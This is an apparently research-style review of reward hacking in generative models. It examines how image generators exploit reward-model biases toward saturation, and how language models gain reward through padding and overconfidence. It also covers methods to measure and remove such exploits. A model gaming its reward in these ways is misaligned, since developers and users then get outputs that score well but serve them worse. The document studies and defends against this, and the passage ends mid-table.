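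*Guidance Matters* generated pictures with Stable Diffusion XL at guidance scales from 5.5 to 20. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", the HPSv2 score rose from 31.45 at 5.5 to 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20. One point on this larger version of the score is one logit, so the rise is about 1.15 logits, equivalent to winning 76% of comparisons. Across a set of 100 prompts, most of the scorers tested gave higher ratings as guidance increased. The exceptions were PickScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor, which doesn't take the prompt as input.

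Stronger guidance can also make pictures match their prompts better, which should raise their scores, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of saturation. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects, colours and positions, Stable Diffusion XL scored 55.8% at a guidance scale of 5.5 and between 56.1% and 59.6% at eight higher scales. Some of the rise in HPSv2 and ImageReward scores may therefore come from better matches to the prompts.

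A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids the problem. It changed only the saturation of 20 randomly chosen photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and tested whether each photograph's score rose with saturation.

| Photographs in which the score... | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| rose significantly with saturation | 14 | 14 |
| rose, but not significantly | 1 | 2 |
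| showed neither | 5 | 4 |

If saturation had no effect, chance would produce a significant rise in about one photograph in 40. The result is good evidence that saturation by itself raises both scores for most photographs, as premise 2 requires. The paper also tested pictures generated for 20 prompts at different guidance scales. Scores rose significantly with saturation for 15 of the prompts with HPSv2 and 12 with ImageReward.

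The full procedure would fill three gaps in this experiment. The experiment used a rank correlation, which detects a general rise but can miss a peak, so it does not show whether scores fall again at extreme saturation. It had no placebo edit, although a general penalty for editing could not easily explain scores that rise from muted to vivid. Nobody asked people about the same versions, so the rise at moderate saturation may only reproduce raters' liking for slightly vivid pictures.

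### Comparing methods at equal guidance

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to ordinary guidance, and often cite higher reward model scores as evidence that the alternatives work. *Guidance Matters* examined how much of the improvement came from the alternatives effectively making guidance stronger.

Write $\Delta\epsilon$ for the difference between the two noise estimates, and $\tilde\epsilon^*$ for the estimate that a new method uses. The method's push away from $\epsilon_{\text{uncond}}$ splits into a part along $\Delta\epsilon$, which ordinary guidance could have supplied, and a part at right angles to it, which ordinary guidance could not:

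$$\tilde\epsilon^* = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + \omega^{e}\,\Delta\epsilon + \epsilon^{\perp}$$

The effective guidance scale is the coefficient $\omega^{e}$ averaged over all the steps. The fair comparison for a method with an effective scale of 9 is ordinary guidance at 9 rather than at the usual 5.5.

The paper applied this to eight methods, including a decoy called TDG. TDG blanks out half the words of the prompt, then steers the picture away from what the weakened prompt would produce. Its designers chose its settings to win as many HPSv2 comparisons as possible. The table shows how often each method beat ordinary guidance on 3,200 prompts, according to HPSv2 and on average across five scorers.

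| Method | Effective scale | HPSv2, against scale 5.5 | HPSv2, at equal scale | Five scorers, against scale 5.5 | Five scorers, at equal scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 12.4 | 91% | 72% | 70% | 62% |
| CFG++ | 9.1 | 83% | 66% | 61% | 53% |
| SAG | 7.4 | 80% | 64% | 60% | 53% |
| SEG | 6.1 | 70% | 66% | 52% | 49% |
| PAG | 6.0 | 68% | 65% | 53% | 51% |
| TDG (the decoy) | 8.3 | 67% | 47% | 56% | 48% |
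| FreeU | 7.4 | 63% | 50% | 47% | 42% |
| APG | 13.3 | 18% | 19% | 41% | 41% |

The decoy got a higher HPSv2 score than ordinary guidance in two thirds of comparisons at the usual guidance scale, but in slightly less than half when the scales were equal. Most of the other gains shrank too. Only Z-Sampling stayed clearly ahead on the average of the five scorers, so it probably does something that raising the guidance scale cannot.

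APG was designed to remove the oversaturation that strong guidance causes. HPSv2 scored the picture made with ordinary guidance higher than the APG picture 82% of the time, while the LAION predictor scored each higher about equally often. APG pictures may differ in other ways too, but a developer who chose between the methods by HPSv2 score would have rejected the one designed to fix the colours.

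The size of the drop shows how strongly each scorer responds to guidance. Average win rates across the eight methods fell by 11.5 percentage points under HPSv2, 7 under ImageReward and 4.5 under PickScore, which the paper lists among the affected scorers despite its smaller drop. They rose by 3 points under the LAION predictor. On a set of 100 prompts, the average drop was about 6 points under HPSv3, a newer version of HPSv2, and 11 under HPSv2.

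Equal guidance is a stricter test than equal saturation because it also removes any benefit from matching the prompt better. A developer therefore can't work out from the drops in the table how much of each gain came from colour. To find out, researchers could reduce the saturation of the winning pictures to the level of the losing ones and score them again.

### What a study of skin lightness shows about the method

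Xu's audit is the most careful example of the graded procedure, but it tested skin lightness rather than saturation or gloss. It changed only the skin in photographs of 210 real faces, in seven steps from 15 points darker to 15 points lighter on the $L^*$ scale. PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and the LAION predictor then scored the 1,470 pictures.

For PickScore and the LAION predictor, the curve was an inverted U. The original scored at or near the top, and both lighter and darker skin lowered the score. A plain regression would have wrongly shown a slight preference for one direction.

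Three placebo edits helped to explain the penalty. The first applied the same lightness shift to everything except the skin, and it lowered scores about as much as shifting the skin did. The ratio was 0.81 for the LAION predictor (95% interval 0.54 to 1.19) and 1.22 for PickScore (0.91 to 1.62), so the penalty was not specific to skin. The second edit rotated all the picture's hues, and the third blurred it. The LAION predictor penalised blur about six times as heavily as changes to skin lightness, while PickScore gave strongly blurred faces higher scores, so a single placebo is a poor guide to how a scorer reacts to editing in general.

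HPSv2 may respond to skin lightness almost as strongly as PickScore, but in the opposite direction. Xu describes HPSv2 as practically insensitive to skin lightness because its penalty index was only −0.0008, compared with 0.088 for PickScore. But if these HPSv2 scores are on its usual scale, −0.0008 is about −0.08 logits. Consistent with this, Xu also found that when HPSv2 picked the best of four versions of a real face, its choices shifted skin tone by 4.3 degrees on a standard scale of skin lightness, compared with 3.2 for PickScore. With the same conversion, HPSv2's reward for blur is about 1.3 logits, compared with 0.35 for PickScore.

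Xu ran the same test on 54 faces generated by Stable Diffusion XL, and many of the results changed. The LAION predictor clearly favoured darker skin on generated faces, with a directional effect of −0.211, but had a much smaller effect in the opposite direction (+0.032) on real faces. Choosing the best of four versions shifted skin tone by 26 degrees on generated faces and only 0.2 degrees on real ones. All three of Xu's measures changed sign for HPSv2, while PickScore's effects mostly shrank. Xu concludes that the results from generated faces came largely from how the generator renders skin, and that bias audits should use real photographs.

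That conclusion suits Xu's question, which was whether scorers treat real people unfairly. For reward hacking, though, an effect that appears only on generated pictures still matters, because the reward model scores generated pictures during training and training can exploit the effect. Researchers testing for saturation therefore need generated pictures to show how much a generator could raise its score, and photographs to help show whether the effect is a general response to colour or depends on one generator's typical output.

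### Why gloss needs re-rendering

A tester can change an image's saturation or contrast by applying one rule to every pixel. No such rule works for gloss, because the sheen on a cheek depends on the shape of the face, the position of the lamp and the roughness of the skin. An edit that brightens the brightest pixels would also brighten clouds, teeth and white shirts.

Xu gives three conditions for a valid pixel edit. It must leave the composition unchanged, it must be reversible and introduce few artefacts, and there must be a reliable continuous measure of the feature. Editing body width failed all three. Stretching people's torsos produced an inverted U in the scores, but scores fell as distortion increased (a correlation of −0.40) and did not correlate with body width (0.00). A crude gloss edit could fail the second and third conditions, since it would add odd highlights and there is no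 agreed measure of gloss in a finished picture.

The alternative is to have another model re-render the picture with a different amount of gloss. Mannering and colleagues used this method on 100 photographs of faces. They used a diffusion autoencoder, which encodes a picture and can rebuild it with one attribute altered, to change 40 labelled attributes at four random strengths each, producing 16,000 pictures. They then correlated the strength of each edit with the scores of seven models, using the caption "a photo of a face" for those that needed one. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation for four of the five models trained on human preferences, from 0.49 for MPS to 0.68 for HPSv2.1. For ImageReward it ranked fourth, at 0.30.

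The same design could test gloss, but it would have a serious confound. An editing model learns an attribute from labelled examples, along with whatever else tends to appear with it in those examples. If the glossy faces in its training data are mostly young people wearing make-up, making a face glossier will also make it younger. PickScore's scores correlated at 0.56 with edits for youth and at 0.51 with edits for lipstick, so a higher score for the glossier face might have little to do with gloss. Xu similarly objects to using diffusion models to change body type, because they may also alter the face, pose, clothing and background.

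Researchers can help control for traces left by the editor by borrowing RATE's second rewrite. They would make a matte picture glossy, make that glossy version matte again, and compare the two edited versions, since both carry the editor's traces. They can also ask people to list every difference they see between the two versions, and discard pairs that differ in age, make-up or lighting.

Computer graphics offer more control, because a designer can change a surface's roughness and keep the rest of the scene fixed. However, scorers may respond to rendered scenes differently from photographs. In *Lost in Read-out*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models whether the quality of each picture was good or poor. Four models' answers correlated with human ratings at 0.57 to 0.74 on photographs but only 0.11 to 0.18 on computer graphics.

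Photography offers another way. When polarised light hits skin, the part that bounces off the surface stays polarised, while the part that enters the skin and comes back out does not. Two photographs from a fixed camera, with the filter on the lens turned to block the surface reflection in one and admit it in the other, therefore differ mainly in sheen. Subtracting one from the other isolates the sheen $S$, and researchers can add it back in any amount $g$ to the matte picture $D$:

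$$I_g = D + g\,S$$

This allows graded edits to real photographs without a generative model, but only for staged scenes. Adding sheen also makes the picture brighter and its colours paler, so researchers would need placebo edits for both changes. The waxy look of AI portraits comes partly from missing skin texture, and this edit leaves the texture in place. The blur results are suggestive, because blurring removes texture and raised both PickScore and HPSv2 scores. But it also softens eyes and hair, so smoothing only the skin would be a better test.

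### Scorers that mark down detail

It is tempting to lump saturation, gloss and fine detail together as "polish" and assume that reward models favour all of it. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, report the opposite for detail. They argue that many scorers give unreasonably low ratings to richly detailed pictures because these scorers grew out of models trained to match pictures with captions. In their account, the match between a picture $v$ and a text $t$ is roughly

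$$\text{match}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}},$$

where $I(v;t)$ is the information they share, and $I(t)$ and $I(v)$ are the information in each. Adding an ornate background to a picture of a cat increases $I(v)$ more than $I(v;t)$, so the match gets worse. The formula is an analogy rather than a calculation that the scorers carry out, but it makes a testable prediction.

To test this, Ba and colleagues took 800 short prompts and had language models add details of style and atmosphere. They then used six generators to make images from both versions. For every generator, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward gave the images from the detailed prompts lower average scores than the images from the short prompts. The LAION predictor, which scores images without using the prompt, gave the images from the detailed prompts higher average scores.

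The drops were small. PickScore's ranged from 0.02 to 0.29 logits, equivalent to favouring the plainer picture in 50.5% to 57% of comparisons, and HPSv2's were about 0.1 to 0.3 when converted to the same scale. But both models usually favoured the detailed picture in a test set that paired pictures from detailed prompts with earlier pictures that people had preferred in a vote. PickScore scored the detailed picture higher 75% of the time and HPSv2 72%. The detailed pictures came from a newer generator, so better drawing probably outweighed the penalty for extra content.

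It is also unclear whether the penalty is a mistake. Someone who asks for a cat may not want an ornate background, and neither comparison asked people to choose between the detailed picture and the plain one. A separate study with ten annotators gives indirect evidence that the penalty is a mistake. After Ba and colleagues trained a generator on a reward that favours the detailed pictures, the annotators preferred its pictures to the original generator's in 71% of comparisons.

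Other reward models can err in the opposite direction. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a prompt for marble sculptures of kidneys with empty space at the top for a headline. HPSv3 gave 10.95 to a picture without the space and 9.28 to one with it. The hypothesis that reward models favor polished images is therefore too vague to test. Testers need to edit each feature separately and plot a separate score curve for each reward model.

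### Contrast and gloss remain untested

No published experiment appears to have changed contrast or gloss in graded steps and scored the results with a current image reward model. The lack of a contrast test is surprising, because it would take little computation. A test that used 60 pictures, and scored the original, six edited versions and six placebo versions of each, would need 780 scores.

Several papers describe contrast as a feature that generators exploit. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) lists contrast, brightness and saturation among the superficial features that can raise a reward, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, names extreme contrast as a sign of reward hacking. Neither claim comes from an experiment that changed contrast alone. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports stronger saturation and contrast in pictures from a clothing try-on system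 trained on overall quality scores. Because the two rose together, the reward might have favoured only one of them.

Informal observations also disagree about colour. *EditReward* (2025) reports that its scorer for edited pictures sometimes gives inflated scores to very bright or saturated edits that people find overprocessed. *Follow-Your-Preference++* describes PickScore as favouring dim light, muted colours and simple compositions, based on a look at sample pictures. That would fit PickScore's weak response to guidance. Training can also make a reward model less sensitive to such features, as when Ban and colleagues randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of their training pictures.

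The closest thing to a measurement of contrast comes from Li and colleagues, who tested general vision-language models of the kind that developers use as AI judges. For 2,015 photographs, they compared each model's answer about quality with a prediction fitted to human ratings from the same model's internal activations. They then correlated both with simple image statistics, holding the human rating constant:

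| Statistic | Five models' answers | Predictions fitted to human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Colourfulness | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Contrast | −0.08 to 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.21 |
| Sharpness | −0.22 to 0.04 | 0.13 to 0.26 |

All five models overweighted colourfulness, which had almost no correlation with the human ratings (−0.02), and underweighted sharpness, which correlated strongly with them (0.60). None overweighted contrast. These are correlations across different photographs, so they have the same weakness as the naive estimates for length. The ratings also concerned technical quality rather than taste. Still, the results suggest that a scorer biased towards strong colour may not be biased towards strong contrast.

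## Following the feature through training and taking it out

A generator trained on a biased reward model may not have exploited the bias. For example, it may have earned higher scores by drawing better hands while its colours stayed the same. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the feature increased during training and how much of the gain in score came from it. They can then remove the feature and check whether raters like the images less without it.

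### Measuring the feature at each checkpoint

During training, developers regularly save copies of the generator, called checkpoints. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same few hundred prompts, none of them from the training set, and measure the feature in the outputs. For text, they might count stock phrases per thousand words, and for pictures, they might calculate the average distance of pixels from grey. They also have to measure the generator before training. For image generators, reusing each prompt's random noise at every checkpoint removes much of the chance variation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reused noise in this way in *Pref-GRPO* when they compared generators trained on different rewards.

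The image settings also affect how to interpret measurements of the feature. Ban and colleagues trained on pictures 512 pixels wide, generated in 10 steps, but evaluated pictures 1,024 pixels wide, generated in 50 steps. A sheen on the training pictures might be weaker on the evaluation pictures. Measuring the feature under the training settings helps explain the reward, but finding out what raters will see requires measuring it under the users' settings.

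Further training can also change a generator's style regardless of the reward. A second run with the same starting generator and prompts but a different reward helps rule this out. If saturation rises in only one run, the reward is the likely cause.

### The feature's share of the gain

The share of the gain that came from feature F is approximately

$$\text{share}_F = \frac{w_F \times \Delta F}{\Delta R}.$$

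Here $\Delta F$ is the average change in the feature during training, $\Delta R$ is the rise in the average score, and $w_F$ is the feature's causal weight, which is how much one more unit of F raises the score with all else equal. This weight comes from matched pairs. For a gain in reward, $w_F$ is the reward model's weight $m$. For a gain in votes, $w_F$ is the raters' weight $h$, and $\Delta R$ is the change in the log-odds of winning.

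Suppose that 100 words of padding raise a reward model's score by 0.2 logits, and that training adds 150 words of padding to the average answer and raises the average score by 1.2 logits. Padding then accounts for 0.3 logits, or 25% of the gain. The calculation must be based on the change in padding rather than total length. If 100 of the 150 extra words contained new information, padding would account for only 0.1 logits, or about 8%.

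The product $w_F \times \Delta F$ approximates $G_F$, the fall in the score when researchers return F to its earlier level in each output. The two can differ considerably, partly because a weight estimated on one part of the dose-response curve may not hold on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 finding that the relation between reward and length flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens, so a weight estimated on short answers would overstate the contribution of length to the scores of long ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by estimating the weight on the trained generator's own outputs, between the old and new levels of F.

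Averages can also hide where the feature increased:

$$\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta F] = \mathbb{E}[w]\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta F] + \mathrm{Cov}(w, \Delta F).$$

Suppose one more unit of gloss raises the score by 0.4 logits for portraits and has no effect for landscapes, and half the prompts ask for each. If training adds one unit of gloss to portraits only, the average weight is 0.2 and the average change is 0.5. Multiplying these averages gives a contribution of 0.1 logits, but the true contribution is 0.2. Training tends to produce this pattern because it increases a feature most where doing so raises the score most.

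Features can also work together. If gloss and contrast raise the score by 0.3 logits only when a picture has both, removing either one loses the whole 0.3, so each seems to account for all of it and their shares add up to 200%. A feature's share is also unstable when the total gain is small. If padding adds 0.5 logits and worse reasoning subtracts 0.3, the total gain is 0.2 and padding's share is 250%. Researchers should report the contribution in logits as well as the percentage.

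### How much of the gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, an early and influential analysis of this kind, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained versions of Meta's Llama-7B on three sets of preferences: human votes on long answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and artificially generated preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD). Answers became longer with all three.

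To separate length from everything else, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. Their measure of the gain at equal length is

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\big(\bar r_b^{\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\text{before}}\big),$$

where $\bar r_b$ is the average score in bin $b$, $n_b$ is the number of answers in it and $N$ is the total.

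| Collection | Average length before and after (tokens) | Gain in reward | Gain at equal length | Share remaining at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 and 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 and 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 and 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

The 98% of the WebGPT gain attributed to length can't all be put down to padding, because comparing answers of equal length also removes the benefit of any extra information. WebGPT answers from before and after training also overlapped little in length, so few length bins allowed a good comparison. When Singhal and colleagues kept the generator closer to its starting point, which reduced the change in length, the gain was much smaller and 15.1% of it remained at equal length. Length still accounted for most of the gain, but the exact share is uncertain.

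A second experiment replaced the learned reward with a formula that looked only at length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the answer has the target length $L$, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. Language models standing in for human raters then compared the trained generators with the original ones.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
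| Training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| No training; longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Generators trained on length alone won about as often as those trained on the learned reward. The last row suggests that a preference for long answers doesn't fully explain this. For WebGPT, the longest of eight answers sampled without this training averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the generator trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training on length must have changed something besides length, and Singhal and colleagues suggest that the generator learned to write more descriptively. Rewarding a superficial feature can therefore make outputs better in ways that matter, so even if a large share of a gain comes from length, that does not mean the whole gain is worthless.

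### Comparing answers at equal length

In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues applied the idea of equal length to win rates. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and developers could raise their results by making answers longer. The length-controlled version fits a regression to the judge's choices, which in simplified form is

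$$P(\text{chatbot wins}) = \sigma\big(\theta + \phi\, g(\Delta\ell) + d_x\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the chatbot's advantage over the baseline, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length, $g$ is a function that is zero when the lengths are equal and levels off for large differences, and $d_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of prompt $x$. The benchmark sets $\Delta\ell$ to zero and reports the win rate the regression predicts. Arena's style control works on the same principle.

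This gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain in votes length accounts for. Suppose a trained generator beats its original version 58% of the time, but only 53% after the correction. The log-odds fall from 0.32 to 0.12, so length accounts for about 63% of the gain. As with the bins, that figure includes the effect of any information the extra length carried.

The correction for length is also incomplete. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 experiment in which one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when researchers varied only the length they told it to write. A difference of a few points between two models whose outputs differ in length may therefore still be due to length. Later researchers have mostly tried to correct the reward model before training, with mixed results.

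### Saturation during image training

Wang and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on scores from HPSv2, a reward model that tends to favour saturated pictures. The score rose throughout training, but at around step 160 the pictures became severely oversaturated. When they trained the same generator on scores from another reward model, UnifiedReward, the pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. The drift changed with the reward, which suggests that the reward caused it.

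Other automatic scores did not reveal the problem. They all rose for the HPSv2-trained generator, while its results fell on tests of whether pictures contain what the prompt asked for:

| Measure | Before training | After training on HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 6.13 | 6.20 |
| GenEval (requested objects, colours and positions) | 62.9 | 59.3 |
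| UniGenBench (a broader test of the same kind) | 61.3 | 58.8 |

Wang and colleagues treat the first three as independent measures of quality, but ImageReward is not independent for saturation, because its scores also rise when someone strengthens the colours of an ordinary photograph. A second reward model can reveal an exploit only if it does not share the first one's bias.

Their explanation for the collapse concerns the training method. For each prompt, the method scores a group of pictures and converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage, which sets how strongly training favours that picture:

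$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Eight nearly identical pictures whose scores differ by 0.001 therefore have as much influence as eight whose scores differ by 0.1, so training magnifies trivial preferences. *Pref-GRPO* instead has a model compare the pictures in pairs and uses each picture's win rate as its reward.

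The researchers also converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates, to check that the improvement did not come only from a better reward model. The drift towards darkness became much weaker, so the size of an exploit depends on the training method as well as on how heavily the reward model weights the feature.

The explanation is less certain than the result. *Pref-GRPO* also divides win rates by their standard deviation, so nearly identical pictures still produce full-size advantages. Another possible explanation is that win rates limit the influence of extreme pictures. In a group of eight, a single outlier's advantage can reach 2.6 with scores, but only about 1.5 with win rates if there are no ties.

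Hong, Kao and colleagues (*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) found a similar drift in a different generator, Janus-Pro. They trained it separately on HPSv2, on an object detector, and on a model that judges whether a picture matches its prompt. Only the HPSv2 runs tended towards vivid, oversaturated pictures. The other two rewards led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Because the generator and training prompts were the same across runs, this is good evidence that HPSv2 caused the saturation. Adding the object detector to HPSv2 made training more stable but left the pictures saturated.

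Both teams identified the saturation by looking at pictures, which is enough to show that it increased but not to estimate how much it contributed to the gain. Estimating that would require reducing the trained generator's pictures to their earlier saturation and scoring them again.

### Taking the feature out

Researchers can remove a feature from finished outputs or train a new generator that never acquires it. Editing finished outputs measures $G_F$ directly, since everything else stays nearly the same. Retraining shows what a developer could release, but the new generator may differ in many other ways.

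In both cases, raters should compare the versions with and without the feature. If the reward falls but raters have no preference, the model gap explains that part of the gain. If raters prefer the version with the feature, they were voting for it too, and whether this counts as reward hacking depends on whether their votes or their stated standard should prevail. If they prefer the version without it, the feature made the outputs worse by their judgment.

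A finding of "no preference" needs a large sample. If removing the feature has no effect on votes, researchers need about 3,900 independent votes to show with 80% power that removal lowers the share of votes won by less than two percentage points.

Singhal and colleagues provide an example with AI judges. Rescaling the rewards during training cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges preferred the model with shorter answers 49% of the time. The extra 100 tokens evidently made little difference to them, although with 500 prompts the true figure could be as low as 45%. On RLCD, the same change shortened answers only from 94 tokens to 82, yet the win rate was 41%. The judges there preferred the model with longer answers, but perhaps not because of length, since rescaling also weakened the training as a whole.

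Hong and colleagues added a second reward that penalised visible faults in pictures. They built it from about 200 labelled pictures by refining the question they put to a vision-language model. GPT-4o then judged the results on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Generator and training | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B, original | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Trained on HPSv2 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Trained on HPSv2 with the penalty | 0.58 | 0.55 |
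| Janus-Pro-7B, original | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Trained on HPSv2 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Trained on HPSv2 with the penalty | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The penalty removed about 28% of the aesthetic gain for the smaller generator and 71% for the larger one. Hong and colleagues attribute the loss to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, the judge had been rewarding the exaggeration. But the penalty also targeted distorted objects, odd lighting and blending errors, so these percentages don't show how much of the gain came from saturation alone.

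### A veto on unrequested photorealism

Ban and colleagues randomly varied brightness, contrast and saturation by at most 5% while fitting their reward model. This should discourage the model from relying on tiny colour differences, but it is less clear that it would stop a generator from raising saturation by 30%. The researchers did not train a version without these changes for comparison.

Their work on exploits came after a first round of training. Stage 1 combined the preference reward with a checklist of what the prompt requested and, for prompts that left little room for invention, a second checklist of unwanted additions. The best Stage 1 generator won 64.2% of comparisons with the original FLUX.2 [dev], as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers then examined 205 of its failures and found two recurring faults. Some images contained garbled or unrequested writing, such as meaningless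 letters on a napkin. Others looked like photographs when the prompt had asked for something else, such as a storybook illustration in the style of Elsa Beskow.

For Stage 2, they built a detector for each fault. A vision-language model can spot garbled writing in a single picture, but excessive realism is harder to judge without a comparison. So for the second detector, they showed the model the new picture beside one the original generator had made from the same prompt, and asked which was more photorealistic. They asked twice, reversing the order the second time, to cancel any preference for one position.

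The photorealism detector applied only where the prompt called for a style other than photography, according to labels that another language model had given the prompts before training.

When an applicable detector found a fault, it vetoed the preference reward:

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

Here $z$ is the picture's preference score relative to the average, and $v$ is 1 if a detector found a fault and 0 otherwise. A photorealistic "cartoon" that scored 1.5 above average would drop to 0, while one that scored 0.4 below average would stay at −0.4. A picture without faults got no bonus. Adding the detectors' results to the total as another reward instead would let the generator gain by passing their checks even if its pictures were otherwise poor.

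| Version of Stage 2 | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Veto, only where relevant | 0.635 | 0.567 |
| Veto on every prompt | 0.559 | 0.500 |
| Detectors as an added reward | 0.526 | 0.473 |

The veto beat the added reward by 11 percentage points according to one judge and 9 according to the other. It also won when PickScore supplied the preference reward (0.571 against 0.419) and, with the original reward model, on 791 prompts from an outside benchmark (0.563 against 0.467). However, Ban and colleagues tried only one weight for the added reward, equal to that of every other part of the reward, so a smaller weight might have done better. The evidence for the gate is more mixed. With PickScore, Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the gated and ungated versions almost equally (0.571 and 0.570).

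The comparison between Stages 1 and 2 is the more important removal test. Adding the detectors did not improve the overall win rate, which was 0.642 before and 0.635 after, well within the margin of error, but it did change why the generator won. Clean text accounted for 9% of Stage 2's wins, up from 3%, and faithfulness to the prompt for 16%, up from 9%. The stable win rate suggests that the two faults contributed little to Stage 1's win rate. If so, the reward had an exploit, but the exploit was not the main source of the measured improvement.

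AI models made all of these comparisons, and each version came from a single training run. Of the trained versions of FLUX.2 [dev], people voted only on Stage 1 and Stage 3, which averaged the weights of the Stage 1 and Stage 2 generators. On Arena's public ranking, the original scored 1,133, Stage 1 scored 1,190 and Stage 3 scored 1,202. Stage 3's 69-point lead over the original corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons between them. Its 12-point lead over Stage 1 corresponds to winning less than 52%, and the margin of error on the Stage 3 score alone was 13 points. The votes show that people preferred the trained generators to the original, but not whether they missed the unrequested photorealism or would prefer the veto to the added reward.

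### When suppressing one feature increases another

Removing one feature can also change others. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on scores from a Skywork reward model, minus a penalty for every token. The penalty was zero, moderate or strong, with four runs at each setting.

| | Original model | No penalty | Moderate penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
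| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The strong penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and got far more trivia questions wrong. Its multiple-choice results did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the correction a success.

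The likely link is hedging, which reward models tend to penalise and which a model can leave out to save words. The researchers did not directly test whether the reward model's higher scores for confident answers caused the change, and less hedging alone does not explain why the answers were wrong more often.

A simple model shows how substitution can happen. Suppose length and confidence start with an average of zero and a variance of one, have a correlation of $\rho$, and follow a joint normal distribution. The reward gives them weights $c_1$ and $c_2$, and $\beta$ is the penalty for moving away from the original generator. Training then changes their averages by

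$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = \frac{c_1 + \rho c_2}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = \frac{c_2 + \rho c_1}{\beta}.$$

With $c_1 = c_2 = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$ and $\rho = -0.4$, length and confidence both rise by 0.3. If a developer removes the reward for length, so that $c_1 = 0$, confidence instead rises by 0.5 and length falls by 0.2 from their starting values. Confidence rises more, though its own reward is unchanged, because the reward for length no longer reduces it.

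Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, whereas the strong penalty left them 22 tokens shorter than the original model's. A removal test should return the feature to its earlier level. The moderate penalty came much closer to doing so, and its effect on trivia accuracy was not statistically significant (the 95% interval runs from 47% to 57%). The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a heavy penalty can do damage, but weaker evidence that undoing the increase in length would do so.

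Researchers who suppress a feature should measure several others in the new generator's outputs, including confidence, flattery and formatting. Few do, and *Reward Bias Substitution* reviewed 30 published works on correcting biased rewards and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Testing the reward model alone cannot rule it out. The paper proves that the same results on a fixed test set can accompany a successful correction, a substitution or an overcorrection, depending on which generator the developer trains.

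### Where users want length

A correction can also fail by removing length that readers value. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a 2025 study in which Bu and colleagues examined two common corrections. One balances the training pairs so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. The other splits the reward model's score into a part for length and a part for quality, then discards the length part. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they more than doubled the error rate on prompts for which annotators preferred the longer answer. After training with balanced data, answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before training. GPT-4o preferred these answers to those from ordinary training 25% of the time and preferred the ordinary ones 45% of the time.

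Bu and colleagues' method keeps the score for length but learns how much length should count for each prompt. GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers 37% of the time and those from ordinary training 28%, although the new answers were shorter on average (228 tokens against 261). This is one training run with one AI judge, but it supports correcting a feature only for requests where it is unwanted, as the photorealism gate does.

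Researchers also need to separate the results of removal tests by type of request. Suppose raters prefer the shorter version 60% of the time when someone asked for a quick tip and 40% of the time when someone asked for a full explanation. If the test includes equal numbers of both requests, the overall rate is 50%, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that raters didn't care about the difference in length.

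## Reaching a verdict, with a worked example

Researchers now know what raters say about a feature, how they vote on it, how the reward model scores it and how much of the gain disappears without it. The table below shows which verdict each combination of these results supports. The table applies only if training increased the feature and reversing that increase lowers the reward. Otherwise, the training run did not exploit the feature, whatever raters think of it.

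| What raters say about F | How they vote on matched pairs | What they do after seeing their own votes | Reward model's weight on F | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It should not count | No preference, or against F | Nothing to resolve | Positive | Exploit of the reward model |
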